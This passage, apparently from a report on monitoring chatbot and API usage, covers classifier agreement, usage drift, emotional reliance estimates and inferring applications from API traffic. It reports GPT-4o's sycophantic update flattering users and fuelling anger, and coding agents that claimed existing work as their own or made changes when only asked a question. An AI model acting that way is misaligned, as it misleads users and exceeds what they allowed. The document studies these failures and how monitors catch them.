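If two people agree on 70% of messages and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.5. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post, reports that the test used 149 conversations and that people agreed at κ = 0.46 on topic and only 0.13 on interaction quality. Agreement of 0.13 is so low that people's labels are hardly a standard for judging a model. The test was also too small to measure errors on rare topics, since a topic that makes up 2% of messages would appear about three times. WildChat's users send more templated prompts than most people do, so the results may not apply to ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

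Other studies also report how closely models' labels match people's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's study, classified 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share their ChatGPT histories. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sorted Microsoft Copilot conversations by area of life. *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024) sorted an earlier set of Copilot conversations by subject and purpose.

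| What the model had to decide | Study | κ, model against people |
|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 0.82 |
| Area of life, such as schooling or leisure | Daepp and Slaughter | 0.74 |
| Subject (25 choices) | Wan and colleagues | 0.70 |
| Purpose (10 choices) | Wan and colleagues | 0.57 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 0.55 |

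Purposes are harder to recognise than subjects, for people as well as models. Wan and colleagues' human annotators agreed with one another at 0.62 on subject and 0.56 on purpose, even though they had fewer purposes to choose from.

### What changed in a year

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work use also grew 3.4-fold in that time, while other use grew eightfold.

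United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that topics also changed, with writing falling from 36% to 24% of messages and seeking information rising from 14% to 24%. A test set that matched the earlier traffic would have contained more than twice as many writing tasks as information requests, but by the end users were sending equal numbers of each.

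To find out whether new users had caused the change, Chatterji and colleagues grouped people by when they signed up and followed each group over time. More than two thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within these groups, as existing users changed how they used ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson found the opposite on Copilot, where newcomers caused most of the drift. An operator therefore can't assume that long-standing customers will keep to the uses it tested, and should track them as well as new customers.

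### When the classifier's errors change too

These trends can be measured because the classifier applied the same definitions to every month's messages. The theorem behind the "Failing Loudly" tests implies that the classifier's mistakes do not hide a trend if its error rates stay constant, though they can make the trend look smaller. If it mislabelled 10% of each kind of message, a true rise from 53% to 73% would appear as a rise from 52.4% to 68.4%.

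Error rates can drift, however. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of conversations labelled "expressing" grew from a few percent to about a fifth. When one of them labelled 194 conversations by hand, the classifier had identified 78% of the expressive ones, but only 35% of those it labelled expressive were. At those rates, if 20% of conversations get the label, 13% of all conversations are wrongly labelled expressive and the true share is about 9%. In the early months only a few percent had the label, so the classifier must have made far fewer of these mistakes then, unless the hand-labelled sample was unrepresentative.

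The likely reason is that people now write requests differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 of the conversations labelled expressive and found that nearly all contained a request, such as a question about a new medicine after a list of symptoms. People may be adding personal details to ordinary questions more often. That change is drift and could matter for safety, but someone who saw only the label would wrongly conclude that people were using ChatGPT mainly to share their feelings.

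### The figures in 2026

OpenAI now publishes the study as a regular series called Signals, using the same prompts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers July 2024 to September 2026. The original release used 100,000 messages a month. At that size, the standard error of a month-to-month change in a category with a 5% share is about 0.1 percentage points, so a change of 0.3 points would stand out. OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy, which makes small changes somewhat harder to detect.

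By August 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia was the fastest-growing use, making up 7.8% of messages in the second quarter, after a new image generator came out in April. The study's fixed list of uses already had categories for making and analysing images, so this growth was easy to measure.

People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This is the report's main evidence for the shift from asking questions to delegating tasks that its title suggests, but it compares settings and doesn't show a change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found no overall growth in delegation among their participants.

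The series also excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. If companies moved their staff from personal accounts to business ones, the measured work share would fall even though nobody had stopped using ChatGPT for work.

### The same conversations sorted two ways

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the conversations they studied using both OpenAI's topic list and open clustering, so the two methods can be compared directly. The clustering started with 500 small groups per country and merged similar ones until roughly 50 topics remained.

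When conversations were sorted by the fixed list, the researchers' participants looked much like OpenAI's users worldwide, with practical guidance at 28.8% of conversations, seeking information at 22.0% and writing at 21.5%. Clustering the conversations revealed differences within these categories. Advice on earning money online made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan, and religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's list has no category for either. The researchers recruited through a site for paid online tasks, which probably inflated the interest in online earning, but sorting by the list would not have revealed that interest however large it was.

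Some of their other examples are weaker. They say the list misses Urdu–English translation in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. The list does have categories for translation and personal reflection, but they lack detail.

Clustering worked worst for comparing countries. The researchers clustered each country's conversations separately and chose by eye when to stop merging clusters, which left 50 topics for India and 36 for Brazil. To compare countries, they had to match keywords in the cluster names and combine the clusters into ten themes. Religion then appeared only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Yet one of the Brazilian conversations they describe begins with a scripture verse and a question about its meaning, so Brazil's religious questions evidently ended up under other headings. Fixed prompts avoid this problem, and outsiders can reuse them on other data, as *How People Use ChatGPT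 in Australia* (2026) does with Australian messages from WildChat.

Errors are also easier to measure with a fixed list. People can label a sample using the same definitions and count the mismatches for each category. A cluster has no definition before the algorithm creates it, so people can only judge whether its members seem to belong together.

A fixed list also costs less to run. Most of Clio's running cost came from summarising every conversation, whereas a classifier only has to return a label. A large model doesn't have to label every conversation. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4 label a sample, then trained a simple statistical classifier on embeddings of the labelled conversations. The small classifier matched human labels of a conversation's purpose 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4.

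That saving can come with lower accuracy on non-English conversations. With one embedding model, the small classifier agreed with GPT-4 on 76% of English conversations and 73% of non-English ones. With another, the figures were 75% and 62%. If a service expanded into new countries, its usage statistics could become less accurate just as its traffic was changing most.

### Where an unlisted use goes

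As with ProxyDrift's labels, a use missing from OpenAI's list goes under "other" or into the nearest category. OpenAI's topic prompt makes the nearest category more likely, because it includes an instruction that "other" should be "pretty rare".

Suppose people begin asking a chatbot to write appeals against parking fines, and these requests grow from nothing to 2% of traffic. The classifier puts 90% of them under "personal writing or communication" and the rest under "other". If those categories started at 8% and 1% of traffic, they would end at 9.6% and 1.2%. Staff would see a small rise in personal writing, but they couldn't tell from the counts that a new kind of request had caused it.

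The "other" share could still serve as an alarm. In monthly samples of 100,000 messages, a rise from 1% to 1.2% is about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. But OpenAI's public figures combine "other" with "unclear" and with questions about the model itself. If that combined group started at 5%, the parking appeals would raise it to only 5.1%, an increase of about one standard error. An operator using "other" as an alarm should count it separately and let the model assign it freely.

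Even then, the alarm detects only uses that fit the list badly. A question about making explosives fits under "tutoring or teaching" or "specific info", and none of OpenAI's 24 topics marks a request as dangerous. The sample is also too small to reveal rare uses. A use that accounts for one message in 10,000 would contribute about ten messages to each month's sample, too few to noticeably change any category's share.

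### Growing the list

Hybrid methods use open-ended discovery to build the list of uses, then a classifier to count how many conversations fall under each. In TnT-LLM, a language model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or so. GPT-4 drafts a list of categories from 200 summaries, revises it with each further batch of 200, and reviews the result. A lightweight classifier then sorts all traffic into the finished categories.

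Wan and colleagues tested this on ten weeks of Copilot conversations from 2023. Less than 0.5% of the test conversations fell into "other", but a list of vague enough categories would cover everything. Better evidence is that human raters generally found the labels more accurate than those made by clustering embeddings and naming the clusters. The advantage was clearest for users' purposes, which embeddings capture less well than the subjects they discuss.

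Wan and colleagues built their list once, but an operator could repeat the revision step whenever "other" grows, using only the conversations in that category. The operator should also cluster conversations within each large category, since most conversations from a new use may be classified there. The parking appeals make up only 2% of all traffic but 19% of "personal writing or communication", so they would be much easier to find by clustering that category alone.

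If an operator adds a category, it can't directly compare the new figures with earlier ones unless it relabels the older messages. Otherwise, a new category for parking appeals would seem to jump from zero to 2% in the month it was added. If the operator no longer has the old messages, it can label one month of messages with both the old and new lists and measure how much each old category loses. The total for a broad group such as Writing stays roughly comparable with earlier months as long as the new category falls within that group.

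A list of uses built from traffic also misses whatever the operator removed beforehand. Wan and colleagues filtered out conversations with harmful or inappropriate content before GPT-4 drafted the categories, in order to protect annotators. That was sensible for a study of ordinary use, but a safety team that copied the procedure would have no categories for the requests it most needs to count.

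## Emotional reliance on ChatGPT: finding a small group in very large traffic

On a service with hundreds of millions of users, something a million people do each week can barely show up in the usage statistics. Emotional reliance on ChatGPT is a well-documented example. OpenAI uses the term for worrying patterns of use, such as when someone becomes exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, about six months after admitting that personal advice had not been a main concern of its safety work.

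### A use that the launch tests left out

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to launch the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. No launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI did not yet use its research on emotional reliance in launch decisions. Users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

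Both the model and the way people used it had changed. OpenAI writes that people had started to come to ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had been less common even a year earlier. So personal conversations were a growing share of traffic before the launch tests properly measured how often the model handled them badly. The update then made the model handle them worse.

OpenAI had some warning from an earlier study it ran with MIT researchers, described in a New York Times article reposted by MIT Media Lab. The study surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But the heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet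 names, which would have been a reason to look at those accounts first.

### The October 2025 estimates

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how common three kinds of warning sign were.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
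| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows overlap.

To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like and how the model should respond, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. A detection system then flagged matching conversations. OpenAI did not report the sample size or the system's error rates. It warns that the estimates may "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change, and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low numbers.

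Suppose a detector catches 90% of reliant users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users are reliant, it will flag 0.23% of all users. If the false positive rate then rises to 0.2%, perhaps because people have started writing more affectionately, it will flag 0.33%. The measured share will have risen by over 40% with no change in the number of reliant users. An operator who knows both error rates can correct for them, but measuring such a low false positive rate requires checking many users. At a rate of 0.1%, reviewers who checked 10,000 unaffected users would find about 10 false flags, give or take 3.

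Counting users is also harder than counting messages. If someone sends 50 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one message in 10,000, the chance of at least one false flag that week is 0.5%. That is over three times the share of users OpenAI was trying to measure. One flagged message therefore can't be enough to count a person as reliant.

### How the share depends on the definition

Broader definitions give much larger groups. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee had shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of chats were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of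 adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health.

These figures count different things (chats, survey respondents and weekly users), so they don't contradict the 0.15%. They suggest that OpenAI's definition covers one end of a continuous range, where a slightly looser cut-off could add many people. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that reaches a similar view. The reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. If psychologists have not settled where the category begins, the people building a detector must set its threshold partly by their own judgment.

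### Later figures describe the model's replies

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate of how many users are emotionally reliant. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share of reliant users had stayed at 0.15%, there would be 1.35 million of them, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

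The later figures measure how well the model responds. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of whether replies broke the company's rules on unhealthy dependence. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 was meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The 50.7% score can be consistent with that claim, because OpenAI built this test, like its main safety benchmark, from cases that its existing models handled badly.

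Clinicians saw a smaller improvement. On 507 difficult conversations about reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the three areas, they agreed on 71–77% of replies. If they had rated half of the replies undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and κ would be about 0.4 to 0.5. Deciding from a transcript whether a person is too attached is probably no easier than judging a reply.

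By 2026, the test consisted of long conversations with a simulated user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 85.7% for GPT-5.1 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.5% for GPT-5.5, and rose again to 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship model. OpenAI also used replayed traffic to forecast that unacceptable replies in its mental health category would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies, but warned that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

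Results from tests and live traffic don't always match. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update, the new version did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations. But an experiment on live users found no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. The test may exaggerate the problem, or the live experiment may have included too few conversations about self-harm to reveal it.

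### What a drift test would need

Suppose that a new use grows from nothing to 0.15% of conversations. (OpenAI's figures are for users and messages, so this is only an illustration.) Even if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses a score that separates the new use perfectly from everything else, the gap between old and new traffic will be only about 0.0015. With *n* conversations in each sample, that gap reaches the 5% threshold when

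*n* = 2 × (1.36 / 0.0015)² ≈ 1.64 million

If the score separates the new use only half as well, *n* rises to 6.6 million.

A large provider has that many conversations, but a test this sensitive would also detect every harmless change of similar size. The usual weekend rise in personal conversations on Claude is about a hundred times as large as the change in this example. The test would set off alarms constantly, and staff would have no reason to connect them with emotional reliance.

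The test needs this much data mostly because it checks for a change anywhere in the range of scores, so its threshold has to allow for random variation among the ordinary conversations in the middle. Someone who already knew that the new use received the highest scores could count only those. Six in the new sample and none in the old would be significant at the 5% level. About 4,000 conversations in each sample would be enough to expect that result, which reduces the data needed by a factor of about 400.

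### Clusters and classifiers at 0.15%

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 150 from the new use. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that a behaviour would almost certainly appear that often in a sample of about 700,000 conversations if its rate was at least 0.00286%. By the same calculation, a use with a 0.15% share would need a sample of only about 13,300.

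So the sample is easily large enough. It is less certain that the audit will detect the relevant cases in it. Williams and colleagues call their evidence for this limited, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking.

Clustering could easily miss the 150 conversations. Emotional reliance is a way of relating to the chatbot, so the conversations might be about insomnia, a quarrel at work or a television series. If a system sorted the sample into 1,000 clusters of 100 and scattered the 150 over 50 of them, each of those 50 would contain three. Anthropic's staff found a 3% mismatch rate in Clio's clusters, so three odd conversations in 100 would look like ordinary sorting errors. If the new use did form its own cluster, that cluster might be too small to meet the minimum size set by the privacy rules.

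A classifier looks for the group directly, but most of its flags will be wrong. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would catch 135 of the 150 and wrongly flag about 999 of the other 99,850:

share of flags that are right = 135 / (135 + 999) ≈ 12%

OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

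The false flags also hide trends. If the use grew from 0.10% to 0.15% between two monthly samples of 100,000 conversations, a perfect classifier would count 100 and then 150, a rise of about three standard errors. The imperfect one would flag 1,089 and then 1,134, a rise of less than one standard error. For that rise to be statistically significant, the classifier would need about 430,000 conversations a month and a steady false positive rate. If that rate rose from 1% to 1.05%, it would add as many flags as the real growth did.

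A second check on the flagged conversations helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave 122 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 92% would be correct. But two language models often make the same mistakes, so the share would probably be lower if the second check were also a language model.

### Filtering before clustering

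The classifier's 1,134 flags are too unreliable to justify action against individual users, but they are a good starting point for clustering. The new use accounts for 135 of them, or 12%, compared with 0.15% of the original sample. If the flagged conversations were sorted into about a dozen clusters, those 135 could well dominate one or two. The false positives would form clusters too, perhaps of people writing romantic fiction, and staff could dismiss those in bulk.

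OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied this approach to its staff's coding agents. A monitor flagged sessions in which the model might have misbehaved, and the company grouped these by the user's situation and the model's harmful action. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags and revealed specific habits, such as treating existing work as the model's own or making changes when the user had only asked a question.

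Staff can filter this way only if they already suspect the general kind of problem. A filter for attachment itself requires a definition of attachment, but a broader filter requires less. If staff kept only requests for life advice, 100,000 conversations would shrink to about 15,000, and the new use would make up 1% of them if all of it counted as life advice. But this filter would remove conversations in which someone became attached to ChatGPT while chatting about football. Conversations the filter rejects never reach the clustering, so staff should also cluster a small random sample of them.

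### Sampling by account, region or growth

Some patterns are visible only across a person's conversations. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their day every evening, and has stopped telling anyone else, may never write a message that looks worrying on its own. OpenAI found in its work on self-harm and threats to others that signals can be spread over many messages or hidden in ordinary ones. Reading one account's history can reveal such a pattern if the operator keeps conversations and can link them. Staff don't need to know the topic beforehand, but they do need to suspect that the problem lies in how people use the product over time.

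They can also sample heavy users more often, as the finding about those users suggests. Suppose the busiest 1% of accounts contain 30% of the reliant users (an invented figure). Then 4.5% of those accounts would belong to reliant users. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 reliant ones, while a sample of 5,000 from the busiest 1% and 5,000 from the rest would include about 230.

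That is a large gain for anyone who wants examples to study. To estimate the overall share, staff would have to weight the two halves by their true size:

overall share = 0.01 × 4.5% + 0.99 × 0.106% ≈ 0.15%

The standard error would be 0.046 percentage points, slightly larger than the 0.039 from the random sample, because 70% of the reliant users are among the ordinary accounts and only half of the sample comes from there. Weighting the sample toward one part of the traffic can improve the estimate when that part contains most of the cases, so staff need to guess correctly where the cases are.

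Splitting traffic by region works when a use is concentrated in one place. If all such conversations came from a country with 2% of the traffic, they would make up 7.5% of conversations there. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 2,000 from that country, enough for the perfect score described above to reveal the change, even after correcting for tests on 50 countries. The analyst only has to suspect that the use varies by country, not know which country it is. Emotional reliance probably isn't concentrated by country, though it may vary by age. OpenAI tests replies to under-18s separately, with stricter limits on emotional reliance.

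Sorting clusters by growth rate requires the least prior knowledge, since staff only have to suspect that something is growing. If a cluster rises from 20 conversations to 60 between two equal samples, the increase is about 4.5 standard errors, enough to stand out even among 1,000 clusters. Sorting this way would probably have drawn attention to the rise in personal advice before 2025. It would have been much less likely to reveal reliance, because growth spread across 50 clusters, with three more conversations in each, is well within chance variation. It also can't find a use that has stayed at the same level since launch.

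### Testing for a suspected group

Once someone has identified a group, a targeted test can measure how the model treats it without waiting for live examples. Collecting 500 conversations from a use that makes up 0.15% of traffic would take a random sample of about 330,000. A prepared set of 500 is enough to distinguish a 95% pass rate from a 98% one. But the operator must know what the bad replies look like and have examples of them. The test doesn't measure how many people are affected, and because it consists of unusually hard cases, staff can't estimate harm by multiplying its failure rate by the group's share of traffic.

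Tests and monitors are much worse at catching problems that nobody has named. OpenAI measured this for its coding-agent monitor on a small set of hand-labelled sessions. For each session, it removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, or left only an outline of it, and ran the monitor again. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but it rated less than half of them at 3. Human reviewers mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed most of these cases.

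OpenAI is developing extra stages to bring unusual cases at the lower levels to reviewers' attention. A chatbot provider could do something similar by clustering conversations that a classifier rates as only mildly concerning and reading the clusters that fit no existing category. The testers who thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off gave OpenAI a similar weak signal of a problem that its launch tests did not cover. The company has since committed to blocking launches on such signals, even when its measurements look good.

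## API traffic: inferring the application behind the requests

OpenAI can read one account's history or sample ChatGPT's heaviest users because it runs ChatGPT itself. A model provider has much less information when another company builds a product on its model through the API. That company's software sends the requests and receives the answers, so the provider doesn't see the end users or learn what happens to an answer. For example, a medical product might show the answer to a patient, pass it to a nurse for checking, or file it unread.

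The requests also arrive separately. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that no metadata links a request to earlier exchanges. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the company has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions, so it has the same problem with agents, which work through a task in many steps. Many apps resend earlier messages with each new one, so a request may contain some of its own history, but the developer decides how much.

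### What a request gives away

The system prompt is often the best clue to the application, because developers tend to describe their product in it, for instance as a support assistant for an airline. But a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" would fit almost any product.

Tool definitions describe functions in the customer's software that the model can call, such as one that books an appointment, so they show which actions the model's output can trigger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public API.

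If thousands of requests share the same 200 words and differ only in one slot, a program is filling in a template, and the contents of the slot show what the template is used for.

A provider can track the timing and volume of requests without reading any text. Anthropic found in its June 2026 data that personal use rises at weekends in API traffic as it does in chat, though from a lower base, so some API traffic evidently follows people's free time. A request to stream the answer, or deliver it piece by piece, is another clue that a person is involved, because streaming is mainly useful when someone is reading along.

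Account details, such as a company name and billing address, identify who pays. They may reveal little about what the company has built.

### A writing account that becomes a triage service

Suppose a marketing firm opens an account in March for general writing, and by June patients are using its product to find out how urgently they need care.

| Clue | March | June | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
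| System prompt | "Rewrite this in plain English" | The same, plus a choice of four urgency levels | A publisher needs practice cases for nursing students |
| Tools | None | A function that alerts a nurse | Developers are building a demonstration |
| Template | Varied drafts | Age, symptoms and duration, always in that order | A clinic is tidying up old notes |
| Timing | Office hours | Day and night | The firm has new clients abroad |
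| Volume | 2,000 requests a day | 9,000 requests a day | The writing business is growing |
| Account details | Marketing firm | Marketing firm | Nothing has changed |

Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Suppose accounts with this much medical text include 20 harmless ones for every triage service. If 80% of triage services and 20% of the harmless accounts are busy at night, night traffic multiplies the odds of triage by 4, from 1:20 to 1:5, or about 17%. If half of triage services and 1% of the harmless accounts have a tool that alerts a nurse, finding one multiplies the odds by another 50, to 10:1, or 91%. Not finding one only lowers the probability from 17% to 9%. The calculation treats the clues as independent within each group, which may be wrong, since a harmless account such as a training simulator for night-shift nurses would have both.

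The firm's own software could also determine the urgency by fixed rules and ask the model only to put the verdict in friendlier words. Those requests would still look like general writing and reveal almost nothing about the application. The model would then have little influence on the verdict, although it could still garble it.

The provider can't tell from these clues who reads the answer. A service that has a nurse check every urgency level can send the same requests as one that shows it directly to patients. A wrong answer is far more dangerous when no nurse checks it, so the provider can't judge the risk from the traffic alone.

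### A million API records

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people and companies use Claude. The September 2025 edition was the first to cover the API. Anthropic randomly sampled a million records from August traffic, each with one request and its answer, and sorted them into O\*NET work tasks and into clusters.

Computer and mathematical tasks made up 44% of the API records and 36% of conversations on claude.ai. Education made up 4% of the API records and 12% of the conversations. Anthropic classed 77% of the API records as automation, in which the customer mostly hands over a whole task, while claude.ai was split almost evenly between automation and collaboration. A single exchange is a weak basis for that comparison, because one message from the middle of a long collaboration can look like a one-off request.

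The sample came from customers who accounted for about half of Anthropic's direct API use. If a use made up 2% of the sampled half, its share of all direct API traffic could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. The Index also excludes requests that reach Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

Privacy rules may also hide individual applications. In the chapter on claude.ai, Anthropic required each cluster to have at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. If it applied the same minimums to the API, an application running under one customer's account could not form its own visible cluster, even with 100,000 requests in the sample.

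Appel and colleagues repeated the analysis with a million records from one week in November 2025. Office and administrative tasks had grown from about 10% to 13% of API records, and the ten most common tasks had grown from 28% to 32%. If the records were independent, random error in these shares would be less than 0.1 percentage points with samples this large.

Labelling is a bigger source of doubt. Computer and mathematical tasks make up 46% of the November API records in one chapter and 52% in another, a gap three times the reported two-point rise since August. Anthropic had also switched to a newer Claude model for labelling, although it had previously found that such switches have modest effects.

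A change in how software divides its work can also look like drift. Anthropic (2026) explains in the March 2026 edition that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Suppose 40 of every 100 jobs are coding jobs and each job takes one request. If an update splits every coding job into five requests, coding rises from 40% to 77% of requests, even though developers are doing the same work.

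The same edition highlighted sales outreach (such as drafting cold emails) and automated trading, two kinds of API work that had at least doubled their share in three months. According to PPC Land, Anthropic looked for tasks that appeared at least 300 times and had at least doubled. In a sample of a million, 300 records are 0.03%, so this rule can detect fairly small uses. But it counts records instead of customers, so a single busy sales platform could meet it.

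When a customer uses the model for trading, API records can show that the model proposed an investment. They can't show whether a person considered the proposal or the customer's software bought the shares immediately, and a safety assessment would need to establish which happened.

People's jobs are also hard to infer from the tasks they bring. In the June 2026 edition, managers made up 23% of surveyed Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. The survey covered Anthropic's own apps, where the company can see much more than through the API.

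### OpenRouter's 100 trillion tokens

Aubakirova and colleagues studied metadata from billions of requests that developers sent to other companies' models through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. OpenRouter serves over 5 million developers and works with more than 60 model providers.

The metadata alone showed large changes. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. Tool calls also became more common. A provider could track all of this even for customers whose text it doesn't retain.

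According to Aubakirova and colleagues, OpenRouter labelled the topics of its 0.25% sample by running up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google text classifier. Users who agree to this analysis pay lower prices, so the labelled prompts probably overrepresent people who care about cost and underrepresent those with confidential data, such as clinics. The researchers dropped labels with confidence below 0.5 and left the "others" category out of most analyses, although a new use might well fall into that category.

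The average prompt of 6,000 tokens is roughly 24,000 characters long, so the classifier would read about the first 4% of it. If that part consists of the developer's standing instructions, the label will describe the application more than the user's question. That would help identify applications, but the classifier would miss changes later in the prompt.

Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025. The starting figure is puzzling, because consistent labels were available only from May. Counting tokens also overstates programming's share of requests. If programming requests are four times as long as others, they account for half of all tokens when they are only a fifth of requests.

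For most of the period, programming often made up over 80% of the tokens for models from xAI, the company behind Grok. In late November 2025, the shares of technology, roleplay and academic topics grew noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues link this to consumer apps that had begun offering an xAI model for free, which probably brought in many people who weren't developers. A safety assessment designed around coding would have covered much less of the traffic after this shift. The researchers could see the change in topics from the labels, but they needed to know about the free offer to explain it.

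The study leaves out models that companies run on their own computers and contains little about large companies' internal systems. The researchers describe the results as indicative patterns from one platform.

### Accounts that carry many applications

An intermediary can look like a single very large customer to a model provider. Suppose the triage service sends its 9,000 daily requests through a reseller that handles 3 million a day. The service would make up all the traffic on an account of its own, but it makes up only 0.3% of the reseller's. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would then need about 411,000 requests from each period to detect the service, even with a score that perfectly separates triage requests from all others.

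The reseller's mix also changes whenever it signs up a new client, so a drift alarm on its account wouldn't show that any existing application had changed. Large companies can cause the same problem. Aubakirova and colleagues, who estimated users' locations from billing addresses, warn that a company may combine activity from several regions under one account.

An intermediary can more easily notice the change because it knows which client sent each request. If the triage service had agreed to the analysis, a 0.25% sample like OpenRouter's would include about 22 of its requests a day, enough to reveal a switch from writing to medicine within days. But OpenRouter uses its topic labels only as totals, without linking them to individual customers, which protects customers' privacy but also hides the switch.

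A provider could ask intermediaries to tag each request with a code that identifies the application without naming the client. It could then monitor the traffic under each code as if it came from a separate account. This depends on the intermediary's honesty and on how much it knows about its clients. People who resell access against the rules, as some did with Claude, would have a strong incentive to supply false codes.

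### Asking customers to declare their use

A customer can easily answer questions that its traffic leaves open, such as whether patients see the model's answers and whether a nurse checks them first. But a declaration describes the product only as it was when someone filled in the form. The marketing firm's March form would still list "general writing" in June, even if its product had since changed. Customers also have a reason to be vague if declaring a medical product would bring extra checks.

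Providers can keep inferences from traffic up to date, and these inferences depend less on the customer's honesty than the customer's own statements do. Providers can sensibly use them to decide which customers to ask again. Once a customer's requests turn medical, the provider would probably learn more by asking directly who reads the answers than by analyzing the prompts further.

Neither the Economic Index nor the OpenRouter study provides an accuracy figure for either method. Both sort requests by task or topic without trying to name the application, and neither compares its labels with customers' declarations. Appel and colleagues checked several new classifiers, including one for whether Claude completed a task. For claude.ai, they compared the classifiers' labels with a researcher's on a small set of conversations that staff could read because users had sent feedback. For the API,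 they used internal and synthetic data, which they acknowledge is not fully representative. They aimed for labels that were directionally correct, even if not exact.

A provider could measure the accuracy of both methods by choosing accounts at random, recording the declared and inferred use of each, and then trying the products. If inference was right for 255 of 300 accounts, its estimated accuracy would be 85%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A random sample of that size would probably miss a use as rare as triage, so the provider would also need to check accounts whose traffic had recently turned medical.

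Outside researchers would struggle to run this test alone. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data. To check inferred applications, researchers would also need to know which customer sent which traffic, and customers might not agree to that.

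## Zero data retention and leaking summaries: how privacy limits monitoring

Some API customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. The provider then has no text from last month to compare with this month's requests. Even when a provider does keep the text, its staff may be allowed to see only summaries, and researchers have found that summaries can also leak private information.

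### What a provider misses under ZDR

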